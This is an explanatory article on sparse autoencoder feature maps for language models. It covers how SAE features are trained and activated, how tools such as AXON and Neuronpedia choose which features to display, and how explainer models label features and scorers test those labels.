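# Sparse autoencoder feature maps: showing which features a prompt activates, and what such displays can mislead about

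## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and what does it mean for one to be active?

A sparse autoencoder feature map displays what happens inside a language model as it processes text. Each of the map's thousands of points stands for a feature, a pattern that a second, much simpler network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), has learned to detect in the language model's internal numbers. When a user enters a prompt, some of the points light up, each with a short label describing what the feature responds to. "Feature constellation" also describes such a display, but it is not an established technical term. Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, published a searchable map of 16,384 features. These displays come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings.

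### What the autoencoder reads

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model turns each token into a list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, the list then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this changing list the residual stream. McCormick (2025) likens it to an assembly line running straight from input to output.

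A language model's internal state at one token and one layer is a fixed-length list of numbers called the activation vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the residual stream vector has 4,096 entries. The model has 32 layers, so a 100-token prompt produces 3,200 of these vectors, counting one per token at each layer.

Individual entries in an activation vector are hard to interpret on their own. Layers contain neurons, units that each output a single number, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while one that responds to only one kind of thing is called monosemantic. Researchers still dispute how hard neurons are to interpret. In the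 residual stream, there is no reason to expect any particular entry to mean anything. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one could scramble the stream's axes, undo the scrambling in the weights that follow, and have exactly the same model.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues showed this by training small networks to store five properties in two dimensions. When all five were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the properties in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Because the directions overlap, the presence of one property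 looks like the faint presence of others, which is called interference. Interference weakens as the space grows, because a space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones it can hold grows exponentially with n.

Superposition may not be the only reason neurons are polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with a single on/off neuron and four equally likely situations, each with its own correct next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires in only one situation and about 0.7 if it fires in two unrelated ones. Training would therefore favour the polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

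### From vector to features and back

If only a few properties are present at any one token, it may be possible to work out which few directions make up the activation vector. This is the old problem of sparse dictionary learning, which an SAE solves approximately with relatively little compute. Two papers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the method at scale. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues applied it to the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer, training SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors. They credit other researchers with reaching the same approach independently. In May 2024, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model.

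An SAE has two halves. The encoder computes one number per feature:

zᵢ = wᵢ · x + bᵢ

fᵢ = σ(zᵢ)

Here x is the activation vector and wᵢ is the direction that feature i reads. The dot product wᵢ · x measures how strongly x points that way, and bᵢ is a learned offset. The rule σ decides whether the raw score zᵢ counts. What comes out, fᵢ, is the feature activation, and a value of zero means that the feature is unlit. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum:

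x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Feature i writes in the direction dᵢ, and c is a constant vector. The dictionary is the full set of features that one SAE learns at one place in a model. A feature's reading and writing directions can differ. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) initialize the two directions as parallel and let them diverge during training.

Whatever the sum misses, x − x̂, is the reconstruction error. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small:

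L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The left-hand term is the squared length of the error. S(f) is a penalty for using many features, and λ sets its weight. In the Anthropic papers, S is an L1 penalty, roughly the sum of the feature activations. Templeton and colleagues multiply each activation by the length of its writing direction before summing. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to match, without switching any features off. No term in the loss measures whether a feature makes sense to a person or whether the model uses it later.

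The error is substantial in practice. The three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activation vectors, so up to 35% could lie outside every feature and would not appear on a feature map. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) replaced GPT-4's activation vectors with reconstructions from a 16-million-feature SAE. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

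### Three rules for switching a feature on

Most dictionaries use one of three versions of σ:

- ReLU keeps every positive score and sets the negative ones to zero.
- TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets all the others to zero.
- JumpReLU gives each feature a threshold. A score above it passes through unchanged and a score below it becomes zero.

The number of features left active on a token is L0, which researchers usually quote as an average over many tokens.

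A small example shows how much depends on the rule. The activation vectors have two entries, and the SAE has three features whose encoder and decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with every offset at zero. The dot products of (3, 4) with these directions are 3, 4 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. For (3, 3), they are 3, 3 and 4.2.

| Vector | Rule | Features lit | Reconstruction | Length of error |
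|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | ReLU | all three | (6, 8) | 5 |
| (3, 4) | JumpReLU, threshold 4.5 | (0.6, 0.8) only | (3, 4) | 0 |
| (3, 4) | TopK, k = 1 | (0.6, 0.8) only | (3, 4) | 0 |
| (3, 3) | ReLU | all three | (5.52, 6.36) | 4.2 |
| (3, 3) | JumpReLU, threshold 4.5 | none | (0, 0) | 4.24 |
| (3, 3) | TopK, k = 1 | (0.6, 0.8) only | (2.52, 3.36) | 0.6 |

The same vector and the same directions can produce three active features, one or none. Whether a feature counts as active therefore depends on both the model and the choices of whoever designed the SAE.

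ReLU does badly in this example because the offsets are zero, and training would lower them. But with every offset at −4.5, the input (3, 4) activates only the right feature, at 0.5 instead of 5, and the reconstruction shrinks to (0.3, 0.4). *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) brought JumpReLU into SAEs to address this problem. A feature's score is often a little above zero when the thing it detects is absent, so ReLU either lets false positives through or understates the true ones. A separate threshold removes the false positives without reducing the strong scores. The paper also replaced the L1 penalty, which pushes every activation down, with a penalty on the number of active features. TopK needs no such penalty because k fixes that number.

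Under TopK, whether a feature is active depends on the other features' scores as well as its own. With k = 1, the feature (0, 1) is active on the vector (0, 4), where its score is 4. It has the same score on (3, 4) but is inactive, because another feature scores higher and TopK keeps only one.

Different features can also rebuild the same vector exactly. The features (1, 0) and (0, 1), with activations 3 and 4, give (3, 4), and so does the single feature (0.6, 0.8) with an activation of 5. An L1 penalty is lower for the single feature, because 5 is less than 3 + 4. The arithmetic doesn't show whether the model represents one property at that token or two.

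A display may use a different rule for which features are active from the one used in training. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so the number of active features can vary from token to token while the average stays fixed. After training, researchers often replace the ranking with a fixed threshold, as *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does. For their Llama-3.1-8B TopK dictionaries, He and colleagues did the same, partly so that a feature would not be inactive merely because others were stronger. According to *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, Goodfire kept plain ReLU for its 2024 demo because TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries seemed to contain some features that fire very often, and it did not want to delay the release to investigate. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features,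 uses much the same page layout for a ReLU dictionary of 24,576 features for GPT-2 small and a JumpReLU dictionary of 65,536 features for Gemma 2 2B, which has an average L0 of 128.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, give good reason to think that setting L0 too low changes what the features are, as well as how many are active. They trained SAEs on artificial data built from 50 known directions, about 11 of them present at a time. With L0 at 11, the SAE recovered the directions. With L0 at 5, every feature was a blend of directions that tend to occur together. These blends reconstructed the data better than the correct dictionary did under the same limit, with a mean squared error of 2.73 against 4.88. The evidence from real models is less direct, because there are no known directions to check against. On Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, classifiers that used only a handful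 of features worked best when L0 was around 200. Many dictionaries on Neuronpedia have an L0 below 100.

### How often a feature fires, and what it stands for

Activation density is the share of tokens in a text sample on which a feature fires at all. The densities of all the features in a dictionary add up to the average L0. For the Gemma dictionary with 65,536 features and an L0 of 128, the average feature therefore fires on about one token in 512.

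Most features may be far from that average. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls features "dense" if they fire on more than 10%, or even more than 50%, of tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fewer than 0.06% of the features in their 131,000-feature dictionaries fired on more than 10% of tokens, but that could still be dozens of points on a map that light up for almost any sentence. At the other extreme, Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, and 65% of the features in their largest dictionary were dead by that test.

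A lit point with a label combines four different things, which are a direction, an activation, a label and a human concept. For one of Bricken and colleagues' features, the direction is a list of 512 numbers, one per neuron, which stays the same whatever text the model processes. The activation is a single number that changes from token to token. The label is "Arabic script", which the researchers chose (on most current displays a language model writes the labels). The concept is Arabic script as a reader of Arabic would recognise it. The activation does not always match the concept. When the activation is above 5, 98% of the tokens are Arabic script, but when the feature is barely active, only 25% are. In a random sample of text, the feature was also inactive on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic word for "the", where a different feature was active instead.

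The word "feature" is used in two ways. Anthropic's papers and Neuronpedia use it for the learned unit, regardless of what that unit tracks. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the unit a "latent" and reserve "feature" for the concept it may capture. There is also no agreed account of what counts as a match between a unit and a concept. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) write that the field lacks a principled definition of "concept". They propose treating concepts as sets of data points, in which case one concept can correspond to several units and one unit to several concepts.

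In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested whether a set of active features behaves like a list of concepts. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" should keep the features for "shovel" active and activate a few more. They built 200 such sequences, with up to five adjectives before each noun, and compared the features active on the noun. Adding adjectives typically deactivated between 20% and 60% of the features that were active on the bare noun. Many of those features were detectable at earlier layers, and in Gemma 3 270M about 80% of these had scores close to zero on the noun, with only a few strongly negative, so most had narrowly missed the activation threshold and were not strongly suppressed. Under TopK, some loss is unavoidable because k is fixed, so every newly active feature displaces another.

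## How does a display turn a prompt into a set of lit features?

An SAE produces thousands of activations for every token, too many to read, so any display has to select from them. *AXON* (2026), by the GitHub user 09Catho, is a convenient example because the program is small and its documentation lists each step. It runs GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 117 million parameters, and draws the active features as a 3D graph as the model generates text.

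### One prompt through AXON

The sample request in AXON's documentation has the prompt "The capital of France is" and a limit of 15 features per token. For each new token, the program goes through these steps:

1. GPT-2 small processes the text so far. AXON copies the residual stream vector at the latest token, just before layer 8. The model's 12 layers count from 0, so eight of them have already run.
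2. An SAE encodes the vector's 768 numbers as 24,576 feature activations, most of them zero.
3. AXON keeps the 15 highest activations and drops any of those below 0.1.
4. It fetches a label for each remaining feature from Neuronpedia.
5. GPT-2 small generates the next token.
6. The browser draws each feature as a node, which is larger and brighter the higher the activation, and draws a line between every two features that fired on the same token.

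The documentation also gives a sample reply, which pairs the token "Paris" with the features "European geography" (activation 14.3) and "Capital cities" (11.7). If the code follows the documented order, these features fired on "is", the last token of the prompt, rather than on "Paris", because AXON copies the vector in step 1 and the model doesn't generate "Paris" until step 5. A feature that fired only on "France" would not appear on the graph, because AXON sends one set of features per generated token and skips the earlier part of the prompt.

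09Catho overstates what the graph shows by calling it "a literal map" of what the model is thinking. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom (2024) trained a separate SAE for each of the model's 12 layers, and the graph uses the one for layer 8. An average of 65 features fire on each token at that layer, so a display limited to 15 leaves out about 50 of them. AXON's slider stops at 30, which still leaves out more than half. The graph also omits the other 11 layers and the part of the vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct. That part is fairly small here, since the layer 8 SAE accounts for 92.6% of the variance. When Bloom replaced the model's own vectors with the reconstructions, the model's average prediction loss rose from 3.3 to 3.45.

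Brightness is harder to interpret than it appears in step 6, because AXON adds nodes as the text grows and fades them gradually. The graph can therefore show features from the current token alongside features from earlier ones. A dim node may be a feature that is weakly active now or one that was strongly active a few tokens ago.

AXON comes with six automated tests. One checks that a prompt about France activates features whose labels concern geography, capitals or Europe. Another checks that running the same prompt three times gives the same top features. A third checks that a code prompt and a creative writing prompt share less than half of their features. These tests would catch a broken program, but they are weak evidence that the labels are right. The France test would pass with any feature that has a suitable label, whatever the feature detects.

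### Other kinds of display

Much of the design of these tools goes back to Anthropic's work in 2023, when Bricken and colleagues published a dashboard for every feature in 90 dictionaries. Each dashboard is a page showing passages on which one feature fires and the output tokens that it makes more or less likely. Background shading shows how strongly the feature fires on each token of a passage, and coloured underlines mark the tokens that the model predicted better or worse when the researchers switched the feature off. Users can search the features in a browser. A second interface starts from the text and shows all the features active on each token of 25 fixed passages.

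sae_vis, an open-source library for building feature displays, offers a feature-centric view, which shows one feature across many texts, and a prompt-centric view, which shows one text supplied by the user and lists the features that score highest on it. Menus let the user pick a token and one of several scoring methods. AXON's graph is a prompt-centric view in three dimensions. A prompt-centric view shows which features fire on the user's text, but not what else they fire on. To see that, the user has to open a feature's own page, which AXON links to when the user clicks on a node.

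Scatter maps show a whole dictionary at once. Most use UMAP, which places high-dimensional points on a plane and is designed to keep nearby points close together. Bricken and colleagues used it to draw 4,096 features from one dictionary together with 512 from a smaller one. In October 2025, Hussein and colleagues at Google's PAIR group published a map of a dictionary from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. They coloured the points by cluster and had a language model name the clusters. Hovering over a point shows its label. Many of the features concern programming, which the researchers think probably reflects the training data.

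Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (2024) presented a similar map for a much larger model. Users could find a feature on the map and raise or lower that feature through Goodfire's API. An earlier Goodfire chat demo, for Llama 3 8B, showed influential features beside the conversation and let users change them. Goodfire had retired the demo and the API by February 2026, but the dictionaries are still in use. Balsam, McGrath and colleagues (2025) released them openly in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, and Neuronpedia now hosts the one for the 70B model.

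The Google and Goodfire maps are for browsing and don't respond to a prompt. To show which features a text activates, a display has to run the model on the text, encode the resulting activations with the sparse autoencoder, and highlight the points for the active features. The points stay in the same positions whatever the prompt. AXON has no fixed map, and its graph grows from the features that have fired so far.

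### What Neuronpedia offers

Neuronpedia, created by the former Apple engineer Johnny Lin, combines most of these forms on one site. In late November 2026, users could search about 50 million features and other vectors there, and the site held more than five terabytes of data. The models range from GPT-2 small to recent ones such as Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Users can also steer models and trace how features lead to an output in a circuit graph, and they can do all of this from their own code.

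Each feature has a page with its label, top activating examples, activation density and the output tokens it promotes. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, a user can also type in any text and immediately see how the feature responds. This makes it easy to test a label. For example, someone who doubts that a feature detects capital cities can try it on sentences about villages.

Users can find features in three ways. They can search the labels for a concept, which requires no prompt. They can use "Search via Inference", which runs a text through the model and lists the features that fire most strongly anywhere in it. Or they can use "TopK Search By Token", which shows the top features for each token separately but covers only one dictionary at a time. Lin (2025) introduced this third tool in *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast*. In Lin's example, a passage about Magna Carta, the top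 result is a feature labeled "historical references", which fires on 14 tokens.

Besides SAEs, the site now hosts natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's internal states into text. In November 2026, it also added 8.6 million neurons from nine models, according to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*.

### Model, layer and dictionary

The builder of a display chooses a model, a layer and a dictionary before the user types anything. The builder also decides how to combine activations across tokens, how to rank the features, where to cut off the list, which features to remove and whose labels to use. Some tools let the user change a few of these settings, but each setting has a default, and a different default would change what the display shows.

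Each dictionary of features comes from one particular model. AXON's users can replace GPT-2 small by editing a few lines of code and loading an SAE for the new model, but none of the old nodes would carry over. A graph of GPT-2 small's features is therefore poor evidence of what happens inside a modern chatbot given the same prompt.

The layer affects how many features light up and what kind they are. In Bloom's dictionaries, the average number of active features per token rises from 12 at layer 0 to 33 at layer 4 and 71 at layer 9. If AXON read layer 0 instead of layer 8, its limit of 15 features would leave nothing out on a typical token. Among Bloom's hand-picked examples, a feature at layer 2 fires on the letter "c" when it is the first piece of a longer word, one at layer 5 fires on thanks and apologies, and one at layer 10 fires on violence and conflict.

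*A black box made less opaque part 1* reports that the most active feature in GPT-2 small changed at every layer tested, for every category of text. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each layer usually has its own dictionary, so the top feature at one layer can't be the same unit as the top feature at another. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* avoids this problem by training a single SAE on every layer's vectors. Individual features were still often active at only one layer for a given token, although the researchers had expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on, since the residual stream carries information forward. A user who sees no feature for a topic at layer 8 might well find one at layer 5.

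Software can read a model's state at several points within a layer, so "layer 8" alone doesn't identify the exact point. Interp-engine, which now runs Neuronpedia's production tools, supports 34 standard reading points, according to *Introducing* (Lin, 2026). AXON reads the residual stream before layer 8 processes it, whereas OpenAI's dictionary for the same layer reads it afterwards.

One model may have many dictionaries. The Neuronpedia page for GPT-2 small lists Bloom's from February 2024, one from OpenAI, one from Apollo Research and several others. Switching between them would replace all the nodes, even on the same prompt. Feature numbers don't carry over between dictionaries. Number 4821 is "European geography" in AXON's sample reply, but in OpenAI's layer 8 dictionary, Neuronpedia labels it as being about the effects of housing costs on workers and employers. A reader therefore can't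 check a screenshot that shows a feature's number without naming its dictionary.

The text used to train a dictionary also shapes what it can display. For its chat demo, Goodfire tried training SAEs on ordinary web text and found that the features were interesting but transferred less well to conversations. The company suspects that many features affecting a chat model's behaviour fire on special tokens that web text doesn't contain, such as those marking whose turn it is. A chat display with a web-text dictionary would probably show many features for topics but fewer for how the model is about to respond.

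### Tokens, ranking and cutoff

A prompt has many tokens, and each has its own set of active features. A display has to combine these sets to produce a single list. The invented activations below show how much the result depends on the method.

| Feature | The | capital | of | France | is | Highest | Sum | Tokens lit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 1 |
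| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 15 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 14 | 3 |

Feature A ranks first if the display sorts features by their highest activation. Feature B ranks first if it sorts them by summed activation or by the number of tokens each is active on. If the display uses only the last token, as AXON does at the start, feature C ranks first and A is unlit.

Neuronpedia's search tools differ in this way. By default, Search via Inference ranks features by their highest activation, while TopK Search By Token ranks them by the number of tokens on which they fire. With the same text and dictionary, A could therefore rank first in one tool and B in the other. The ranking also depends on which tokens are selected. An example in Neuronpedia's documentation runs a sentence about Charles Dickens's *Great Expectations* through GPT-2 small. When the user selects only the words "Great Expectations"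 and ranks by the sum over those tokens, the results change, and a feature that fires on "Great" comes first.

A display can rank features by activation or by activation as a share of each feature's own peak. By share of peak, a feature at 5 that never exceeds 6 (83%) ranks above a feature at 14 that sometimes reaches 60 (23%), even though its activation is lower. Goodfire's chat demo used attribution, an estimate of how much each feature contributed to a particular output. The company summed the scores across all tokens because taking the maximum, or showing each position separately, was much less reliable for finding features worth changing.

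The display then has to limit which features it shows. AXON uses two cutoffs, a maximum number of features and a minimum activation, and on most tokens the maximum probably decides how many features appear. With 65 features active on average and a maximum of 15, the minimum activation of 0.1 matters only if fewer than 15 features exceed it. The maximum also affects how connected the graph looks, because AXON draws a line between every pair of features it shows for a token. Five features produce 10 lines, 15 produce 105 and 30 produce 435. A user who moves the slider from 5 to 30 will see a much denser graph, although nothing in the model has changed.

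Some cutoffs remove features from the top of the list, because features that fire on almost any text can crowd out more informative ones. TopK Search By Token has a slider that hides features above a chosen activation density. On the page for Goodfire's Llama 3.3 70B dictionary, Neuronpedia sets it at 0.75%, which hides any feature that fires on more than about one token in 133. A button also hides the marker at the beginning of the text, because activations there can be high enough to obscure all the others.

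A filter like this can also hide the feature someone is looking for. Lin looked for a feature in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary that responded to any word starting with "z". Such a feature should fire more often than one for "zebra" alone, so Lin raised the density limit before searching, and found a candidate. It fired on all 427 words starting with "z" that Lin tested from an English Scrabble list. With a stricter limit, the search might have returned only features for particular words, and a user could have concluded that the dictionary had no general one.

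### Removed features and labels

Whoever runs a display may also delete features from it. Goodfire removed about 30% of the features from its Llama 3.1 8B dictionary and about 3.5% from the one for Llama 3.3 70B. Some were harmful features that the SAEs had learned from real chat logs, most of them related to graphic descriptions of crime. Others were dead features. Goodfire didn't say how many of each it removed.

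Deleting a dead feature doesn't change the display, because the feature would never have lit up, but deleting one that detects violent crime leaves a gap on the prompts where a safety researcher would most want to see it. The user can't tell this gap from a concept the SAE never learned. The 30% could be mostly dead features, or it could include thousands of working ones. Goodfire did offer safety researchers access to the unfiltered dictionaries.

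Labels are the last choice, and they give the display its meaning for most users. AXON takes its labels from Neuronpedia, where a feature can have more than one. On Neuronpedia, feature 8703 in AXON's dictionary has one label from GPT-3.5 about editing and formatting text, and another from GPT-4o-mini about awards and nominations in the entertainment industry. For feature 4841, also on Neuronpedia, GPT-3.5's label is about physical appearance and settings in a story, and GPT-4o-mini's is about humorous and absurd characters. With either label, the node would have the same position and brightness, but a user would get a different idea of what the model had detected.

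Labels can also change. In November 2025, Neuronpedia announced new labels for many Gemma Scope features in *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*. The labelling model had been given new instructions, but the features were the same. AXON saves every label it fetches in a local file, so one user can still see an old label after another has received the new one.

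The labelling instructions can matter as much as the model that follows them. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes labelling the neurons of a small OpenAI model trained only on Python. Existing methods gave unhelpful labels such as "snippets of code", while a method written for Python gave more specific ones, such as "for loop and its iterable". The same methods also label SAE features. A display with the old labels would have suggested that the model had only a vague representation of the code it was processing.

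If Neuronpedia has no labels for a dictionary, AXON shows feature numbers instead, such as "Feature 4821". The rest of the graph works the same way.

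## How does a feature get its label?

Training a sparse autoencoder produces thousands of numbered features without labels. The labels usually come from a language model, called the explainer, which reads passages on which a feature fires and describes what the passages have in common. Another model, the scorer, may then test how well the label predicts where the feature fires. In the standard method, both models receive only text and a few numbers, with no access to the inside of the model under study, so a label is a guess from a small sample of what the feature does.

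The method was first used on neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label neurons in GPT-2 from texts on which they fired, and then to score the labels. OpenAI's announcement of the same name covered every neuron in GPT-2 and called the labels imperfect. According to the version that AI Singapore (2024) reposted, the vast majority of the labels scored poorly. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its labels based on how the neurons responded to them.

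In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested these GPT-4 labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL by checking whether each neuron fired on all texts that refer to the labelled concept and on no others. Even the highest-confidence labels had high error rates. Later in 2023, Bricken and colleagues applied the same kind of labelling to SAE features.

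### From a text sample to a phrase

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, describes its version of the pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024). The pipeline first runs the model on 10 million tokens of text, in passages of 256 tokens, and records where each feature fires and how strongly.

This sample limits which features can get a good label. In a 131,000-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features never fired in the sample, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. On text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired.

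For each feature, the software then picks 40 passages of 32 tokens each. It puts double angle brackets around the tokens on which the feature fires and lists their activations after the passage. The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, gets these passages with instructions to describe the pattern briefly. The instructions come with worked examples, in which passages have phrases such as "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye" in brackets. The sample answer for these passages describes common idioms in text with a positive tone.

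The instructions tell the explainer that it need not mention uninformative passages and must not list several possible interpretations. A feature that responds to two unrelated things will therefore probably get a label for one of them, or a label vague enough to cover both. The researchers also expect the pipeline to do badly on features that depend on longer stretches of text, because the passages it shows the explainer are short.

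A reasonable label can still be much broader than the evidence for it. One feature fired in passages containing "will return to", "circle back" and "forced to retreat". The first half of Llama's label describes prepositions and verbs of "directional movement or change", and only the second half mentions that these often indicate a return or reversal. Someone who read only the first half would expect the feature to fire on "walk into".

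This method appeals largely because it is cheap. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that its pipeline could interpret 1.5 million GPT-2 features for $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. In the later paper, Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing labels, without scoring them, at $200 per million features. They also found that Claude's labels scored little better than Llama's and that both resembled a human's.

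### What Neuronpedia's explainers see

In its older method, Neuronpedia showed a feature's top activating examples to GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4, and some of the resulting labels had a score out of 100. Two of its newer methods use short excerpts. *np_max-act-logits* shows the model that writes the label 24 tokens around the point where the feature fires most strongly, the token at that point, and the 10 output tokens that the feature promotes most. It is an attempt to reproduce the labelling method from Anthropic's work on attribution graphs. *np_max-act* leaves out the promoted tokens and forces the model to be concise.

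The promoted tokens come from a single multiplication:

ℓᵢ = W_U dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction that feature i writes, and W_U is the matrix that turns the model's final internal vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The feature promotes the tokens with the highest values in ℓᵢ. The calculation skips the layers between the feature and the output, so it is less reliable for features in early layers.

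Many of the labels from these recipes are a word or two long, such as "office", "many" or "future". They fit easily on a map, but they can hide large disagreements between the models that write them. Gemini 2.0 Flash labeled feature 1 in a layer 0 dictionary for Gemma 2 2B "con", while GPT-4.1 nano labeled it "science/tech". Neuronpedia shows the same excerpt beside both labels, a phrase from a medical paper containing "non-consecutively". Gemini apparently described the word fragment, and GPT described the subject of the passage.

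Labels can also contain plain errors. For a GPT-2 small feature, OpenAI's o3 produced a label that begins "3 – TOP_POSITIVE_LOGITS mostly photography terms" and ends with "photo captions". The model seems to have copied part of its working into the answer. A map would show that whole string next to the feature's point.

### One feature, two labels

Feature 11894 at layer 3 of GPT-2 small has two labels on Neuronpedia. One is about words related to the term "Constellation", and the other is about the concept of "constitution". Their meanings have almost nothing in common, so a reader might conclude that the feature is polysemantic or that one label is wrong.

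The promoted tokens suggest a simpler explanation. The feature probably fires on "const" at the beginning of a word and makes the possible endings more likely. The most strongly promoted token is "ellation", with a value of 1.40, and "itution" is fourth with 1.10. Eight of the top ten make English words when "const" is put in front of them (constellation, constitution, constitutional, constabulary, constipation, constantly, construed and constrict), while "rament" and "encies" do not. This explanation is an inference from the endings and the two labels, because the feature's page shows no activating examples. The feature's activation density of 0.007%, or about one token in 14,000, fits all three explanations.

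If the inference is right, each label names one word that begins with the fragment. A display that used this feature could then show "Constellation" for a prompt about a police constable. Neuronpedia's live test would be a good way to check the inference, since the feature should fire on part of "constabulary" but not on "Orion". "Constitution" would be a less reliable test, because GPT-2 has single tokens for many common words and may never process "const" separately.

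Showing the explainer the promoted tokens would probably have helped here, but it isn't a general fix. When EleutherAI gave explainers extra information of this kind, scores did not improve significantly. The models tended to overanalyze and focus on irrelevant details, which made the labels vaguer.

### How to score a label

A label can fail because the feature fires on texts without the labelled concept (low specificity) or stays inactive on texts with it (low sensitivity). EleutherAI treats the label as a classifier and calls these failures low recall and low precision, respectively. The three most common scores detect them to different degrees.

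Simulation is the original score from Bills and colleagues. The scorer reads the label and predicts how strongly the feature will fire on each token. The score is the correlation between the predictions sₜ and the real activations aₜ:

r = Σ(sₜ − s̄)(aₜ − ā) / √[Σ(sₜ − s̄)² · Σ(aₜ − ā)²]

The bars denote averages over all tokens. A score of 1 means predictions and activations rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Researchers usually calculate the score on a mix of top-activating examples and random texts.

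In detection, the scorer reads whole texts, usually five at a time, and decides for each one whether the feature fires anywhere in it:

detection score = (activating texts accepted + non-activating texts rejected) / all texts

Fuzzing works on tokens. The scorer sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places:

fuzzing score = (correct markings accepted + incorrect markings rejected) / all texts

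Guessing would score about 50% on either test if both kinds of text were equally common. In 2024, scoring 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B cost about $590 by detection and $680 by fuzzing. Simulation cost between $3,600 and $18,700, depending on the method.

EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a test has 100 texts on which the feature fires, 60 with "don't stop" and 40 with "won't stop", and 100 on which it does not fire. Each text is 32 tokens long, the feature always fires with the same strength, and the scorer applies the label perfectly. The non-activating texts are either random, in which case "stop" appears only once across all 100, or chosen so that each contains one "stop" in another phrase, such as "bus stop". Fuzzing uses only the activating texts and marks the wrong tokens in half of them.

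| Label | Simulation, random texts | Simulation, "stop" texts | Detection, random texts | Detection, "stop" texts | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 0.99 | 0.70 | 99.5% | 50% | 100% |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.77 | 0.77 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the non-activating texts are chosen at random, the label "stop" scores almost as well as the correct one, even though it would be wrong wherever the word refers to a bus stop. Detection reveals this error only when the non-activating texts also contain the word. Simulation still gives the label 0.70, because the scorer marks the right token in every activating text and correctly leaves thousands of other tokens unmarked. Fuzzing gives it a perfect score, because this version of the test uses only activating texts.

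The choice of non-activating texts therefore matters a lot, and most pipelines choose them at random. Paulo and colleagues note that most features fire on less than 0.1% of the data, so a random text is unlikely to contain the token the feature fires on. The test then can't distinguish a feature for a word from a feature for that word in one context. They suggest using texts that activate other features with similar writing directions, which would be much harder to tell apart from the activating texts. The problem gets worse with larger dictionaries, whose features tend to be more specific.

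The same label can get very different scores depending on the scoring method. One Gemma 2 9B feature activates on verbs in phrases such as "this is needed because", and its label describes verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, because the scorer could recognise a marked verb of the right kind but couldn't identify which sentences would activate the feature. Another label, for web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could easily recognise the marked text as a web address but struggled to predict which parts of the address would activate the feature.

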